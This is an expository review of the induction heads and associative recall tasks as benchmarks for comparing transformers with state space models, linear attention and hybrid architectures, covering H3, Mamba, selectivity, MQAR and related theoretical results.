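# The induction heads task as a test of state space models and other non-transformer architectures

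## The task and the two kinds of memory it compares

The induction heads task is a small synthetic test for sequence models, the family of neural networks that includes language models. The model reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or arbitrary symbols) in which token A comes just before token B. When A appears again, the model has to output B. Researchers use this and closely related tasks to compare the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, with designs meant to replace it.

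A transformer keeps a record of every token it has read, so its memory grows with the input. Many proposed replacements, including state space models (SSMs) and linear attention, compress the input into a memory of constant size. They therefore need less computation on long inputs, but they can lose information from the input.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, define the task exactly. At every position, the correct output is the token that immediately followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank symbol if the current token has not appeared before.

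### The circuit behind the name

The name "induction heads" comes from research into how transformers work internally. A transformer moves information between positions with attention heads. At each position, a head computes three vectors called the query, key and value. It takes the dot product of the current query with the key at each position so far, uses a softmax to turn these scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted average of the values.

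A single attention head has trouble completing the pattern A B ... A because the position it should copy from holds B, and nothing in B's vector shows that A came before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found that small two-layer transformers solve this with two heads in sequence. A head in the first layer writes the identity of the previous token into each position. A head in the second layer, the induction head, builds its keys from that information. Its query comes from the current token, A, so it matches positions right after an earlier A and copies B.

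Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, trace the circuit on the string ACABDACDCA:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C | A |
| First head adds | none | A | C | A | B | D | A | C | D | C |

At position 10 the current token is A. The second head matches this against the bottom row, where A appears at positions 2, 4 and 7. The construction uses the rightmost match, position 7, and outputs the token there, C.

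The circuit works for any A and B. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where the ordinary statistics of text don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on this test. A head counts as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the predicted probability of the token it attends to (copying).

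Architecture designers care about such a simple pattern in large part because of the same paper. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, during the same period that transformers become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They argue that these heads may account for most of that ability. The evidence is causal for small attention-only models, where removing the heads removes almost all of the ability, but mainly correlational for large models.

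### Associative recall

The induction task is a form of associative recall, which means returning the value that accompanied a key earlier in the same sequence. In an example from Lindqvist and Orvieto's *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), a text mentions that Maya left her notebook in the kitchen, and a later question asks where the notebook is. The key is the notebook and the value is the kitchen.

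The synthetic test goes back to Ba and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, as Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, instead credit Olsson and colleagues, whose work came later. Ba and colleagues showed a network a list of keys, each with a digit, then a question mark and one of the keys. The network had to produce the matching digit. They pointed out that a standard recurrent network must somehow hold all the pairs in its hidden activity by the time the question arrives.

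Keys and values have separate roles in associative recall, whereas each token in the induction task is a value for the token before it and a key for the token after it. The same circuit solves both tasks. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), who brought both tasks to SSMs in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, treat them as closely related and say they differ in how many key-value pairs the model has to keep.

### Why the standard test uses two layers

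The circuit needs one head to run before another, but heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a one-layer transformer cannot implement it. This does not rule out one layer solving the task some other way.

In practice it doesn't seem to. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated character sequences with the statistics of Shakespeare, but changed what followed a few trigger characters. Each trigger always had the same successor within a sequence, and the successors were redrawn for each new sequence. After a trigger's first appearance, a two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted its successor with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same throughout training, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%.

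Sanford and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer must grow with the input to solve the task, however it is trained. If it has h heads, vectors of dimension m and p bits of precision, the product h × m × p must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length n. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a constant number of heads, a constant dimension and precision that grows only as log n. Doubling the sequence length therefore doubles the size a one-layer transformer needs, but adds only a constant number of bits of precision to a two-layer one.

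The proof treats the transformer as a conversation between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a string of k bits. Bob has a position in that string and wants to know the bit there. Only Alice may send a message, and she does not know Bob's position. She has to send at least k bits, because with fewer, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would get the wrong bit for one of them at any position where they differ.

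Now suppose a small one-layer transformer solves the induction task. Alice and Bob build a sequence together, in which Alice's bits fill every second place. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants, a 0 before each of the others, and one more question mark at the end. If Alice has 0110 and Bob wants the third bit, the sequence is

0 **0** 0 **1** ? **1** 0 **0** ?

with Alice's bits in bold. The correct output at the last position is whatever followed the earlier question mark, which is Bob's bit. The output of a head there is a weighted average over all positions, and in a one-layer model the weight of each position depends only on its own token, its place and the final question mark. So Alice can work out her half of the average alone. She sends Bob the average of her values and the total weight behind it, which takes a number of bits proportional to m × p for each head. Bob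 adds his half and reads off the answer. If h × m × p were much smaller than k, Alice would have got away with too short a message, which is impossible.

The protocol does not work for a transformer with two layers. After the first layer, the vector at each of Alice's positions also contains the token from the previous position, which only Bob knows, so Alice can no longer compute her half.

The theorem is about growth, so it rules out very little on the short sequences of a small test, since one head with 64 dimensions at 16 bits already gives a product of 1,024. For such sequences, the case for two layers rests on training results like those of Bietti and colleagues. That case also applies only to the ordinary transformer. Olsson and colleagues changed the attention key to blend the current token's key with the previous token's, in a proportion the model learns. One-layer models with this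 change showed the jump in the use of context that ordinary one-layer models never show. The task requires each key to contain the preceding token, and a second attention layer is one way to achieve this.

### A growing cache and a fixed state

When a transformer generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all past tokens in a key-value cache. Each new token adds a pair, and nothing overwrites the old ones. Memory grows in proportion to the length of the input, and so does the work for each new token, because the model compares the new query with every stored key.

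An SSM keeps a fixed set of numbers, its state, and updates it at every step. In the form that Fu and colleagues give, the state x_i and the output y_i are

x_i = A x_(i-1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

where u_i is the current input and A, B, C and D are learned matrices. A determines how the old state carries over, B how the input enters, and C how the output reads the state. D passes the current input straight through. Unrolling the recurrence shows that an input from j steps ago reaches the output through the factor C A^j B. That factor depends on how long ago the input came and not on what it was, a restriction that later SSMs lift.

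Linear attention arrives at a fixed state from the other direction. It starts from attention and drops the softmax. What remains is a product of queries, keys and values, and the order of multiplication is free, so the model can combine keys with values first and bring in the query afterwards. As Lindqvist and Orvieto write it, in simplified form, the state is a matrix S_t that changes by

S_t = S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T

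and the output for a query q_t is S_t^T q_t. The term k_t v_t^T is an outer product, a table of every entry of the key times every entry of the value. Multiplying out, the output equals the sum of all past values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the query.

Linear attention uses much less memory on long sequences. If each key and value has 64 numbers, a head's cache holds 128,000 numbers after 1,000 tokens. The linear attention state holds 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers and stays that size even after a million tokens.

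A fixed-state model can run the induction algorithm too. Koren and colleagues studied Mamba, a widely used SSM, and describe a simplified single layer that solves associative recall. A short convolution, which is a filter over the last few tokens, joins each token to the one before it, as the first attention head does in a transformer. The state then sums the outer products of each token with its predecessor. When a key appears again, the model multiplies the state by it to get the token that followed that key, plus some residue from all the other tokens.

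### Interference

The residue comes from keys that overlap. Take two keys of length one, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and store the value 5 under the first and 10 under the second. The state is

5 × (1, 0) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (11, 8)

Querying with the first key should return 5, but it returns 11. The dot product of the two keys is 0.6, so 0.6 times the second value is added to the first, giving 5 + 0.6 × 10. Querying with the second key similarly returns 13 instead of 10. If the second key had been (0, 1), at a right angle to the first, both answers would have been exact.

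Softmax attention has the same overlap between keys but can suppress its effect. Its scores for the two keys are 1 and 0.6. If the model makes its query vector ten times longer, the scores become 10 and 6, the softmax puts about 98% of the weight on the first key, and the output is 5.09. Linear attention has already added the two values together, so a longer query only scales the wrong answer up to 110.

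In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) conclude that exact retrieval needs keys at right angles to one another, and that a space of d dimensions has room for only d such keys. As a remedy, they have the model look up what the state already returns for a key before storing a new pair, then write only the difference between that and the new value. This update is known as the delta rule. In the example, the second key at first returns 3, so the model adds 7 × (0.6, 0.8) and the state becomes (9.2, 5.6). The second key now returns exactly 10. The first returns 9.2, which is better than 11 but still far from the correct value of 5.

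In practice a model's output only has to be closer to the right token than to any other, not exact. Random vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so they are nearly at right angles when d is large, and the leftover terms partly cancel because some are positive and some negative. On this basis Koren and colleagues show that the state a model needs for reliable recall grows linearly with the number of pairs and only logarithmically with vocabulary size. They also prove a matching lower limit, so no other scheme can do fundamentally better. Consistent with this, Lindqvist and Orvieto found in training experiments that the number of pairs their linear attention models recalled rose roughly in line with state size. Accuracy fell smoothly as they added pairs, as expected from interference.

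### A limit that no update rule can escape

Interference depends on how a model writes to its state. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024), well known for its copying experiments, also proves a limit that holds for any fixed-state model, regardless of its update rule or number of parameters.

In the copying task, a model reads a string of L symbols from an alphabet of D symbols and then reproduces it. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on its state, so a model with M possible states can produce at most M different outputs. There are D^L possible strings, so if every string is equally likely, the model copies at most a fraction M/D^L of them correctly. It therefore fails on more than half of the strings if its state holds fewer than L log₂ D - 1 bits. For strings of ten binary digits, this threshold is 9 bits. A model with an 8-bit state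 has only 256 possible states for 1,024 strings, so it must fail on at least three quarters of them.

A transformer avoids the limit because its memory grows with L. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies by an extended form of induction, matching the last n tokens instead of just the last so that repeated symbols do not cause errors. Its width needs to grow only logarithmically with the length of a random string, but its cache still grows linearly. The counting argument shows that this cache is close to the least memory any model could use for copying.

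Models of realistic size are often far from this limit. Jelassi and colleagues consider a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each, or 32,000 bits in total. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so the state has room for roughly 2,000 tokens. A single pair takes about 31 bits and fits in one of the 1,000 numbers. If a test marks in advance which pair will matter, a model with a state this size cannot fail for lack of room. Jelassi and colleagues add that a model with enough room for its whole input may still not learn to use that room.

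## Recalling one item: the H3 and Mamba tests

The induction heads task became a test for SSMs in December 2022, when Fu and colleagues used it to find out why these models predicted text less well than transformers. A year later, *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) used a longer version, and its model answered correctly even on sequences of a million tokens. Both tests require the model to return only one item, which limits what a high score can show.

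### The marker task and the pairs task

Fu and colleagues' induction head task uses sequences of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 20. One token is a special marker, which appears once somewhere in the sequence and again at the end. The model has to output the token that followed the marker the first time. In the sequence

a b c d e ⊢ f g h i ... x y z ⊢

the answer is f. This is narrower than the definition by Sanford and colleagues, under which any token can trigger recall at any position.

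Their associative recall task uses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 10. The sequence lists keys with their values and ends with one of the keys, as in

a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a

where the answer is 2. Nothing in the sequence reveals in advance which key will come back, so the model has to keep all the pairs.

Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models, only 32 dimensions wide, on 5,000 examples of each task. The models differed in what took the place of attention. S4D is an SSM with a fixed diagonal matrix A. Gated State Spaces multiplies the output of an SSM by a gate computed from the input. H3 is the layer that Fu and colleagues designed themselves. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

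| Layer | Marker task | Pairs task |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The older SSMs did much better on the pairs task, even though it needs more memory. One reason is that guessing is easier in that task. Pairs can also repeat. In Fu and colleagues' formal version of the task, which has four keys and four values, a sequence of 20 tokens shows each pair two or three times on average. A model that misses a pair once can still pick it up later, whereas in the marker task the answer follows the marker only once.

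### How an H3 layer recalls a pair

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older SSMs lacked two abilities: remembering the token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens from different parts of the sequence. They built H3 to supply both. In its simplest form the layer computes

Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

where Q, K and V are queries, keys and values, as in attention, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The shift SSM holds the last few inputs and moves them along one place at each step, so it can output what it received one step earlier. The diagonal SSM can hold a value for the rest of the sequence.

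Suppose the layer has to recall the pair (a, 3). The table traces a simplified head dedicated to the key a.

| Token | c | 1 | a | 3 | b | 2 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: is this token a? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shift SSM: was the previous token a? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift SSM × V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal SSM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q: is this token a? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
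| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

When the token 3 arrives, the shift SSM outputs 1 because the previous token was a. The first multiplication therefore passes the 3 to the diagonal SSM and blocks the values 1 and 2, which followed other keys. The diagonal SSM adds up its inputs, so it holds the 3 from then on. The second multiplication keeps the stored value out of the output until a appears again.

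A single H3 layer is enough because its shift SSM does what the first attention head does in a transformer's induction circuit. The full construction by Fu and colleagues uses a separate head for each of the four keys and represents each value as a pattern of zeros and ones. If (a, 3) appears twice, the stored pattern doubles in magnitude but stays recognisable. If the values were stored as plain numbers, as in the table, the 3 would become a 6.

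H3 also handled sequences longer than those it was trained on. A model trained on 20-token sequences scored 98.4% on the pairs task with 40-token sequences.

### Does the test predict performance on text?

Fu and colleagues then trained 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. S4D reached 24.9, Gated State Spaces 24.0, H3 21.0 and the transformer 20.6. A hybrid of H3 layers and two attention layers did best, at 19.6. Fu and colleagues took these results as evidence that solving the synthetic tasks carries over to real language.

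Test results broadly matched language modeling performance, since the two layers that passed the tests also predicted text much better than the two that failed. The match was not exact, because Gated State Spaces scored below S4D on both tests but had better perplexity. Its perplexity improved to 19.8 when Fu and colleagues gave it two attention layers, almost level with the H3 hybrid. A couple of attention layers seem to make up for most of what the other layers lack in recall, so the tests are more informative about models without attention than about hybrids.

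### Selection

H3's two SSMs are still fixed filters, which weight an earlier token only by how long ago it came. Gu and Dao argued that this was a basic weakness and used the selective copying task to show it. In this task, the model reads a few data tokens scattered among noise tokens, then has to reproduce the data tokens in order.

If the spacing never changes, a fixed filter can do this by reaching back the right number of steps. Random spacing breaks the method. Take these two inputs, where dots are noise and the model has to output A at position 7 and B at position 8:

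A · · B · ·

· · A · B ·

In the first input, A is six steps before the position where the model has to output it. In the second, it is four steps before, so a filter that reaches back six steps picks up noise. A gate can multiply the noise by zero, but that doesn't help because the data tokens stay in the same positions.

Gu and Dao's solution, which they call selection, is to compute some of the SSM's parameters from the current input. These are B, C and a step size Δ, which controls how far the state moves at each token. In the simplest case, with a single number h as the state, the update becomes

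h_t = (1 - g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t

where x_t is the input and g_t is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on x_t. At a noise token the model can set g_t close to 0, which leaves the state as it was. At a data token it can open the gate and write. The state then depends on which data tokens came and in what order, and hardly at all on the noise between them. The price is that a selective SSM no longer works as a convolution, which was the fast way to train SSMs, so Gu and Dao had to write a new algorithm for graphics processors.

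They tested selection by swapping layers in and out of three architectures. S4 is a fixed SSM, and S6 is the same layer with selection. Hyena is a learned long filter, also fixed. Each sequence had 4,096 tokens, of which the model had to copy 16. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Inner layer | No gating | H3 architecture | Mamba architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 18.3 | 57.0 | 56.4 |
| Hyena | not tested | 30.1 | 28.4 |
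| S6 | 97.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

The ordinary H3 model scored 57.0 and Mamba scored 99.8. Gating around a fixed SSM helped somewhat, but selection helped much more, even without gating.

It is less clear which selective parameter matters most in models trained on text. Gu and Dao considered Δ the main source of improvement. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, measured which parts of the state carry the signal in trained Mamba models, and found that these parts change with the input, mostly because of B and hardly at all because of Δ. Both claims can be true, since Bhattacharya measured where in the state the signal is rather than how long it lasts.

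### The million-token result

For the induction heads task, Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of 16. They then tested them on lengths from 64 up to 1,048,576. The attention models came in three versions, which differed in how they encode position. The table shows a selection of the results, again in percent:

| Model | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
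|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, absolute positions | 100 | 58.6 | 26.6 | 7.8 | not tested |
| Attention, RoPE | 100 | 83.6 | 31.3 | 5.5 | not tested |
| Attention, xPos | 100 | 99.6 | 67.6 | 7.8 | not tested |
| H3 | 100 | 80.9 | 39.5 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Hyena | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| Mamba | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mamba had perfect accuracy at every length tested, up to about 4,000 times its training length. No other model stayed accurate beyond twice the training length. Gu and Dao stopped testing attention at 16,384 tokens because of memory limits, but its accuracy was already close to the 6% that guessing would give.

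Every model in the table solved the task at its training length, so the results differ only in how well each model extrapolated. How quickly the attention models failed depended on their position encoding, which suggests that unfamiliar positions were the problem. They can't have failed for lack of memory, because their cache holds the whole input. Too little training doesn't explain the failures either, since Gu and Dao trained the RoPE and xPos versions for twice as many steps as Mamba.

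*Griffin* (2024) repeated the experiment with Hawk, another recurrent model with a fixed-size state, using the same training length and vocabulary size. Hawk also extrapolated perfectly to sequences several orders of magnitude longer, and a transformer again did not.

### What a pass proves

How much a model has to remember depends on the exact format of the sequences, which Gu and Dao describe only vaguely. Their appendix gives the training schedule but not the layout. In the main text, they call the set-up comparable to that of Fu and colleagues, which suggests a single marker, but they illustrate it with the words "Harry Potter", where "Potter" should follow any later "Harry". *Griffin* describes its version more clearly. The sequence is random, with a special token at a random place, and the model has to recall the token right after it.

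With one marker and a vocabulary of 16, the answer carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Once the model has stored those bits, it only has to keep them and ignore the rest of the sequence, however long that is. Even if any token could trigger recall, the model would only need to store the latest successor of each of the 16 tokens, which takes 64 bits at any sequence length. The test therefore measures whether a model can ignore distractors over a long distance, and barely tests how much the model can store.

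A commenter in an online forum made much the same objection, calling the extrapolation graph somewhat misleading. If a text consists of N tokens followed by the same N tokens, Mamba cannot predict the second copy perfectly once N is large enough. The commenter accepted that Mamba can store a limited number of tokens if it is predictable which ones it will need, and was unsure how much this limit hurts performance in practice.

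The objection is right about capacity, and it follows from the counting argument of Jelassi and colleagues. The result is still informative, because H3 also had to carry only 4 bits and was at chance long before a million tokens. But the graph doesn't show that Mamba can use a million tokens of context.

Hawk passed the induction test but did much worse at finding a person's number in a phone book included in its input. A version with 7 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text, did reasonably well with very short phone books and failed as they grew. The comparison is imperfect because the Hawk that passed the induction test was a much smaller model trained on that task alone, but the failure is what one would expect from a small fixed state.

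Other papers use the name "induction heads" for tasks with very different demands. In *Flash STU* (2024), every token apart from the marker and the answer is the same blank, so there is hardly anything to confuse with the answer. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) varies the keyword and reveals it only at the end, so the model has to remember which token followed each possible keyword. With 1,000 different tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes up to about 15,600 bits. A score on "induction heads" therefore means little unless the task format is also given. Multi-query recall, which tests many pairs at once, measures capacity more directly.

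### What selection can and cannot do

Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, worked out what selection contributes to Mamba. They call Mamba's induction test a simple version of the task, and their analysis helps explain how a model can pass the test at such lengths.

In a fixed SSM like S4D, the influence of an old input shrinks by a constant factor e^(-λ) at each step, where λ is a learned decay rate. In S6 the factor is e^(-λΔ), where Δ depends on the current token. Memory still decays exponentially, but the model can almost stop the decay by making Δ tiny, which Huang and colleagues describe as freezing time. With λ = 1 and Δ = 0.000001 at every distractor, about a third of a stored value remains after a million tokens. A fixed SSM can also slow its decay by learning a small λ, but then it retains the distractors for just as long.

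However, because Δ depends only on the current input, selection can't use a token's position unless the input includes it. Huang and colleagues trained models to remember the fifth token of a sequence, using S6 without the convolution and gating that surround it in Mamba. S6 scored 8%, but it scored 100% when they added the position to each input. S4D scored 8% with or without positions.

The marker task has the same difficulty. The model has to store the token after the marker, but that token is identical wherever it appears. In *Context-Selective State Space Models*, Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2025) call Mamba's mechanism token-based selectivity. They propose computing the gate from the state instead, so that the same token can have different effects in different contexts.

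In a follow-up, *Where Should a Gate Look?*, Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026) prove that no stable model can solve every case of the marker task if its state is a single number and its update depends only on the current token. This holds even with three tokens in the vocabulary and sequences of length five. If the gate depends on the state, a single number is enough for any vocabulary and any sequence length. The first marker pushes the state to a large positive value, which opens the gate for the next token. Storing that token nearly closes the gate again. The proof assumes real numbers of unlimited precision, and it does not show that training would find the solution.

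Zattra and colleagues also trained larger models on sequences of 128 tokens with a vocabulary of 1,024. S6 without the rest of the Mamba block scored 2.0%. A simplified model with an input-based gate scored 0.5%, one with a state-based gate 83.6%, and one that used both 99.6%. The input-based gate did better than the state-based gate on selective copying with five data tokens, where each token shows whether it is worth keeping, scoring 26.7% against 9.0%. The model that used both again scored highest, at 88.1%.

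These results qualify Gu and Dao's claim that Mamba's perfect score on their test came from its selective SSM layer. Selection can explain how Mamba retains the answer through a million distractors, but another mechanism has to identify which token to store. Mamba's short convolution can do this by mixing the previous token into the current input.

With that help, Huang and colleagues show that a single layer can solve the induction task as Sanford and colleagues define it. Their construction gives each token of the vocabulary its own column in the state, which holds whatever came after that token most recently. When a token gets a new successor, the model has to erase that token's column and leave the others alone. Mamba's step size can't do that because it varies across the rows of the state, so Huang and colleagues made it vary across the columns instead. In their experiments, the modified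 model matched or beat Mamba at every size they tried.

They also prove that selection isn't strictly necessary for recall. A one-layer Mamba with a fixed S4D core can retrieve values for many keys using the convolution and the gate, but it must be wider than a model with selection.

The size of their induction construction depends on the vocabulary, not the sequence length. For V tokens, the state has 2V × V entries, which is 512 for the 16 tokens of Mamba's test but 5 billion for a language model's vocabulary of 50,000. Koren and colleagues give much tighter bounds, under which keys share space in the state.

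## Recalling many items: multi-query recall and copying

By 2023, several gated convolutions, such as H3 and Hyena, could solve the single-query recall tests as well as attention. These layers mix positions with a learned filter and multiply the result by a transformed copy of the input. Models built from them still predicted real text less well than transformers. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) traced most of the difference to recall, the skill those tests were meant to measure, and introduced a harder test that showed the difference.

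### Recall in real text

Arora and colleagues trained 17 language models on the Pile, a large text collection. The models included transformers, H3, Hyena, and RWKV, a recurrent model whose layers can also be written as gated convolutions. They then looked separately at AR hits, which are tokens that a model could predict by recall. A token is an AR hit if it completes a pair of neighbouring tokens already seen in the same context and the pair appeared at most 1,250 times in the training data. The limit excludes pairs like "Barack Obama", which a model may have memorized. In one document, the name of a bistro, Maison Bergey, reappeared after more than 700 tokens, and the transformer completed it but RWKV did not.

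AR hits made up only 6.4% of tokens but explained 82% of the average gap between gated convolutions and attention. Arora and colleagues calculate this share for each model by multiplying its extra loss on AR hits by 6.4% and dividing by its extra loss on all tokens. For example, a Hyena model with 158 million parameters had a loss of 1.61 on AR hits, against 0.77 for a transformer. The difference of 0.84 adds about 0.054 to the overall loss, which accounts for the entire overall gap of about 0.05.

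The 82% is an average over nine models with up to about 360 million parameters, for which the share ranged from 58% to 100%. For a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters, the share was only 40%, so other weaknesses mattered more at that size. The recall gap was still large, however. On AR hits, this model had a perplexity of 3.43, while a transformer with 70 million parameters, trained on a fifth as much text, reached 2.41. These perplexities mean that the small transformer gave the correct token a probability of about 41% on (geometric) average, and the large Hyena model about 29%.

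The gap was also wider for rarer pairs. At about 350 million parameters, Hyena trailed attention by 1.85 perplexity points on all AR hits, but by 12 points on pairs that appeared only once in training. This is the expected pattern if Hyena relied more on memorized pairs and less on the context.

AR hits measure recall only roughly because they require an exact repeat. If a writer explains that an iPhone was over budget and that they bought an Android phone instead, a model can use this to predict "cheaper" later in the text, but the word is not an AR hit. The proportion of AR hits also varies with the text and the tokenizer. Lindqvist and Orvieto later counted 1.7% in a collection of educational web pages.

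### Many queries at different distances

The older tests asked one question per sequence, at a fixed place, with a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text calls for several recalls at varying places, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Arora and colleagues therefore proposed multi-query associative recall (MQAR). In their example, the model reads

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

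and has to answer 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

Arora and colleagues used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values, with new random pairs in every sequence. Each sequence began with the pairs, and each key then appeared once more, usually after a short distance but sometimes after a long one, as repeated pairs do in real text. They trained two-layer models on 100,000 sequences. They varied the sequence length and the model width from 64 to 512, tried four learning rates for each model and reported the best accuracy.

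Attention with a width of 64 solved the task at every sequence length. The gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length.

Arora and colleagues blame the filters, which are the same for every input. In the example above, A returns after 10 places, C, F and E after 8, and B after 16. A filter that looks back 8 places does so from every token, so it finds the earlier C, F and E but misses A and B. Different channels can have different filters, so a model with enough channels can cover every distance. But the vector at each position then has to hold a copy of the whole sequence, so the model's width has to grow with the sequence length. Eyuboglu, Arora and Zhang (2023), in *Zoology (Blogpost 1)*, attribute the difference to the order of operations, since a convolution moves tokens before comparing them, whereas attention compares them first and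 then moves only the value it needs.

This also helps explain how H3 passed the older test. A model can easily give each of four keys its own head, but it would need 4,096 heads to do the same for the 4,096 possible keys in the newer test.

The theory behind the claim is less complete than the experiments. Arora and colleagues prove that gated convolutions can solve MQAR with a number of layers that grows slowly with the sequence length, and they describe a two-layer solution with a large width. They observed in training, but did not prove, that two-layer models need this much width.

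### Fixed filters and small states

Fixed filters and a small state can each make a model fail at MQAR, but for different reasons. Fixed filters cannot reach back the right distance for each query, even if the model still has the whole input. With a small state, the model can fail even if it always searches for the right key, because the state no longer holds the key-value pair clearly enough.

Arora and colleagues varied the two demands separately. Lengthening the sequence with the same number of pairs created more distances, which hurt the gated convolutions. In another experiment, they fixed the length at 256 and raised the number of pairs from 8 to 64. RetNet, a recurrent model that computes what it stores and retrieves from the current input, then needed a larger width, and with it a larger state. Attention restricted to the last 32 tokens did well up to 16 pairs, which take up exactly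 32 tokens, and worse beyond that.

To test the filter explanation directly, they gave BaseConv, a minimal gated convolution they designed, filters computed from the input by comparing token identities. BaseConv then solved MQAR with an almost constant width.

The two explanations are hard to separate for some models. H3 and RWKV can both run as recurrences with a fixed-size state, so either cause could limit them. In a test of larger models, Arora and colleagues gave sequences of 1,024 tokens to RWKV and to the transformer Llama 2, both with 7 billion parameters. As the number of pairs rose from 16 to 256, RWKV's predictions of the values got worse, while Llama 2's stayed equally good. This result fits both explanations, because more pairs need more memory and also create more distances.

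### Adding a few attention layers

If recall is the main weakness, a little attention in the right places should repair it. Arora and colleagues replaced three BaseConv layers with attention layers. In some versions, the attention worked only at selected positions: random ones, those where the current token had appeared before, or up to 256 positions chosen by a small learned component. The table shows perplexity for models with about 360 million parameters:

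| Model | All tokens | AR hits | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| BaseConv | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| BaseConv + attention at random positions | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
| BaseConv + attention at repeated tokens | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| BaseConv + attention at learned positions | 9.59 | 2.61 | 10.58 |
| BaseConv + attention everywhere | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

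Attention at repeated tokens removed most of the gap on AR hits, while attention at random positions did not help. This is good evidence that the missing ability was recall. The hybrid with attention at every position beat the transformer with 18% less computation. The two models were nearly equal on AR hits, so almost all of the hybrid's lead came from other tokens. Convolution and attention layers therefore seem to complement each other in ways beyond recall.

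Later hybrids use the same approach on a larger scale. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared different ratios of linear to full attention layers. The ratio hardly affected scores on general language tasks. On a long-context recall benchmark, models without full attention scored from about 0.1 to 0.35, and most designs came close to the full-attention score of 0.42 once every fourth layer used full attention. The Ring-linear models in *Every Attention Matters* (2025) use less full attention, with one such layer for every four linear layers in the smaller model and one for every seven in the larger.

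### MQAR in 2026

Designers still use MQAR to compare new ways of storing context. *Memory by Design* (2026) uses it and also measures recall on rare pairs in real text, where attention still performed best.

Islam and Cong (2026, *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention*) used it to test a compromise between a fixed state and a full cache. They built on log-linear attention, which divides the past into blocks, smaller for recent tokens and larger for older ones, and keeps a separate state for each block. After 15 tokens, the blocks contain 8, 4, 2 and 1 tokens, from oldest to newest. The number of states grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, but old tokens share a state with many others. Islam and Cong added a second set of blocks in the opposite order, 1, 2, 4 and 8, so that the beginning of the text is also stored in fine detail.

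The models had two layers of width 64 and were trained on sequences of 512 tokens. The table gives their average accuracy in percent over ten training runs. Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba, has a fixed-size state.

| Model | 32 pairs | 64 pairs | 96 pairs | 128 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 90.7 | 79.2 | 63.7 | 48.5 |
| Log-linear | 93.3 | 83.9 | 71.0 | 57.3 |
| Bilateral log-linear | 99.7 | 98.5 | 95.9 | 90.3 |
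| Transformer | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

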